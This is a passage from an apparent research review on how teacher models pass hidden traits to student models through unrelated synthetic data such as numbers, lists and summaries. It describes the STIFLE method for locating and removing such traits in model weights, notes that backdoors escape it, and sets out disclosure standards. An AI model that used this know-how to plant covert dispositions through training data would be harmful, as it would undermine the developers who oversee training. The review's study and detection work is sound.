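gain(teacher's trait, answer) = average of log [P_after(answer) / P_before(answer)]

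over ten questions such as "Name your favorite color". The gains form a matrix with a row for each teacher and a column for each answer. The researchers built 30 such matrices, using five models and several kinds of output, including two-digit numbers, chemical symbols, maths solutions and Python code.

In 678 of the 900 rows (75%), some other answer gained more than the one the teacher favoured. In 508 of those rows, an answer from the same group, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region, gained more than the favoured one. For example, when the teacher favoured emerald, the student shifted more towards green than towards emerald.

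In one student of a teacher that preferred vermilion, log probability rose by 10.89 nats for red and 6.21 for scarlet compared with a control student, but by only 0.16 for vermilion. Of the probability the student gave to the 30 colours, 83% went to scarlet, 17% to red and about 0.001% to vermilion. A laboratory that tested only for vermilion would have found almost no effect, although the numbers had greatly changed the student's colour preferences.

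The 75% figure should be treated with some caution. A rare answer can gain a lot of probability and still be rare, so the answer that gains most is not always the one a student would give. The researchers checked final probabilities for 90 of the students and found that another answer was more probable than the teacher's trait in 72, but that count includes answers that were already more probable before training. They also scored exact strings, such as "blue" in lower case, and did not count what the students wrote freely. Each result comes from one training run, and every student shared its teacher's base model.

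The matrices also show why a control student is necessary. "Blue" was the original model's favourite by far, but after 43 of 471 training steps on two-digit numbers, its probability had fallen for 29 of 30 teachers.

Zhao and Zhong trained students on numbers from 100 teachers that each favoured two colours. The two colours shifted the model's activations in similar directions for half the pairs and in opposing directions for the other half. Preference for one colour ended up above the control and preference for the other below it in 22% of the similar pairs and 58% of the opposing pairs. A self-description makes many more than two claims, so its hidden influence could strengthen one disposition and weaken another, and the average score across both might not change.

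Testing everything is impossible, but a forecast that takes little compute can help decide what to test. The researchers took the change in activations that a teacher's prompt causes, added 30% of it to the untrained model's activations, and recorded which answers became more likely. In twelve settings with Qwen, the correlation between this forecast and the actual transfer pattern ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. The invented laboratory could do the same with its self-description and expand its tests to include the behaviours that shift most.

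### STIFLE and the search for a trait in the weights

In October 2026, Egan and colleagues published STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), a method that needs no list of possible traits. It relies on a trait affecting everything a teacher writes, while the skills a student learns vary from task to task.

To test it, they first needed many tasks that transmit the same trait. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as both teacher and student, they showed that animal preferences passed from teacher to student through eight kinds of text that earlier work had not used for this. Five were lists of human names, colours, chemical elements, musical instruments and minerals. The other three were solutions to maths problems, answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. Every task had a control student whose teacher had a neutral system prompt.

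The strength of transfer varied widely. Lists of names transmitted preferences for all nine animals tested. Summaries made one student name whales almost every time but transmitted no preference for giraffes. After training on maths or common-sense reasoning, students showed little preference unless the test questions also asked for reasoning, which fits the earlier evidence that the prompt's context matters.

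STIFLE then works as follows:

1. The same teacher writes m datasets, each for a different task.
2. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on each dataset, and record the resulting change in its weights, Δ_j.
3. They compute the average change, Δ̄, and the scatter matrix S, which describes how the individual changes vary around that average:

S = (1/m) Σ (Δ_j − Δ̄)(Δ_j − Δ̄)ᵀ

4. They estimate the direction of the trait as û = S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1.

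Multiplying by the inverse of S gives less weight to directions in which the changes vary more between datasets. Suppose the changes average 1 along the trait's direction, with a variance of 0.01, and 5 along a useful skill's direction, with a variance of 4. The average change then points mostly towards the skill, by 5 to 1. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 1.25 for the skill, so the estimate points towards the trait by 80 to 1.

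Egan and colleagues prove that this works under three assumptions. Every dataset must push the weights in the trait's direction, and more consistently than in the direction of any shared skill. The strength of the trait must not rise and fall with the strength of a skill from one dataset to another. Finally, the effects specific to each task must mostly cancel out in the average.

For each test they estimated the direction from nine tasks and applied it to a student trained on a tenth, using

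new weights = base weights + Δ − α(Δ · û)û

At α = 0 the student is unchanged, and at α = 1 the edit removes its whole change along û. In the paper's highlighted examples, which cover owls and butterflies on five tasks, some value of α up to 1 removed the learned preference and kept the student's task performance. The paper reports the same for the remaining tasks and animals, except that it has no performance measure for code.

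Much larger edits can reveal the trait. With α between about 5 and 8, the model mentioned the animal even when answering unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a researcher who had never suspected a love of owls could notice it. This is strange because any α above 1 pushes the weights in the opposite direction from training. The direction may represent the animal's prominence more than a liking for it, which would fit the finding that these models also named the animal when asked which one they disliked.

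STIFLE always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. In a space of about 20 million dimensions, nine changes will normally agree exactly along some direction. That direction could represent a habit of giving short answers, or just the general effect of fine-tuning on this model. Also applying the method to the neutral teacher's datasets would show which findings are specific to the trait.

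The assumptions also exclude some of the traits that matter most, such as backdoors. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers inconsistently is less dangerous because students do not reliably inherit it. This understates the danger of a backdoor, which does its harm by appearing only in certain contexts, and they acknowledge that they have not tested such traits. All their experiments used one model, rank-8 LoRA and short prompts about animals.

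The laboratory could also try an ablation. It would have the prompted teacher write nine unrelated datasets, find the shared direction, remove it from the student trained on the self-description, and see whether that student still behaves better. If the improvement survived, that would be good evidence that it did not depend on this hidden signal. The laboratory would learn little if the improvement disappeared, because the readable self-description may have moved the weights in the same direction as the hidden signal, and the edit would then remove both.

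### When a control removes the effect under study

The same problem raises a more general objection, that strict matching can remove what a researcher wants to study. A self-description may work partly because it is in the first person or sounds calm and considered. In the experiment that inserted reflections on a constitution into pretraining text, third-person versions did little to make models follow the constitution. If the researchers had rewritten all the reflections in a neutral third person to match a control text, they might have concluded that reflections on values do not work.

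Whether style is a confound depends on the claim. If a laboratory wants to know whether its training recipe improves behaviour, the style and the teacher are parts of the recipe, so all 20 points in the invented example count. If it claims that a model behaves better because it has learned what it is, the teacher's 6 points do not count, because another laboratory that used a neutral teacher to write the same content would get only 14.

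The laboratory can control for style without removing it. It could write the same claims in several styles, including the original one, and write passages with other content in each of those styles. If the improvement appears with the claims in every style, the claims are probably the cause. If it appears only with the first-person versions of the claims, it depends on the combination of claims and voice, just as the effect in PersonaFactory depended on the combination of messages and replies. A person could also write some of the passages in the teacher's style, which would keep the visible features but remove most hidden traces of the teacher.

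Some features are still hard to separate. A calm tone may be so closely tied to the meaning of a self-description that no natural text has one without the other, and an experimental arm that separates them may contain text that nobody would train on. A laboratory can then report the effect of the whole passage without attributing shares of it to tone and meaning.

### What a paper should disclose

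*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution*, a 2026 paper on synthetic speech, makes a general case for recording how synthetic data is generated. It distinguishes how each item was generated from how it affected a model, and argues that attributing behaviour becomes ambiguous when researchers discard the generation record. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), which describes a tool for producing synthetic data, says that such data is "selected, not merely generated". Rejected examples and validation scores are therefore often as useful as the final dataset.

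Legal disclosure rules require less. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires a public summary that covers whether a developer created synthetic data for training and which models generated it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) explains that California's AB 2013 also covers how developers generated and filtered the data. A general description could probably satisfy both laws without revealing that two datasets came from differently instructed copies of the same model.

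To support a claim that two training sets match, a paper should report:

- **Writers.** The exact model that wrote, rewrote, judged or filtered each part of each arm, and whether it shares a base model with the student.
- **Instructions.** Every system prompt and request, including prompts removed before training, and any other text the writer could see. This applies to a student's written reasoning as well as its answers.
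- **Sampling.** The temperature, the random seeds, and how many times the researchers generated each dataset independently.
- **Selection.** The filters, the number of examples each one rejected in each arm, and whether the same requests survived in both. The rejected examples should be available too.
- **Final data.** The number of examples and tokens in each arm, the distribution of lengths, and which files the arms share exactly.
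- **Training and testing.** The method, including the LoRA rank if there is one, the optimizer, the learning rate, and the system prompts in training and in testing.
- **Outcomes.** Every behaviour the researchers tested, including those that did not change, with results for the untrained model and each control student.

The paper should also state the level at which the arms match. "The same prompts and similar lengths, but differently instructed teachers" is less impressive than "matched data", but it lets readers see which explanations have not been ruled out.
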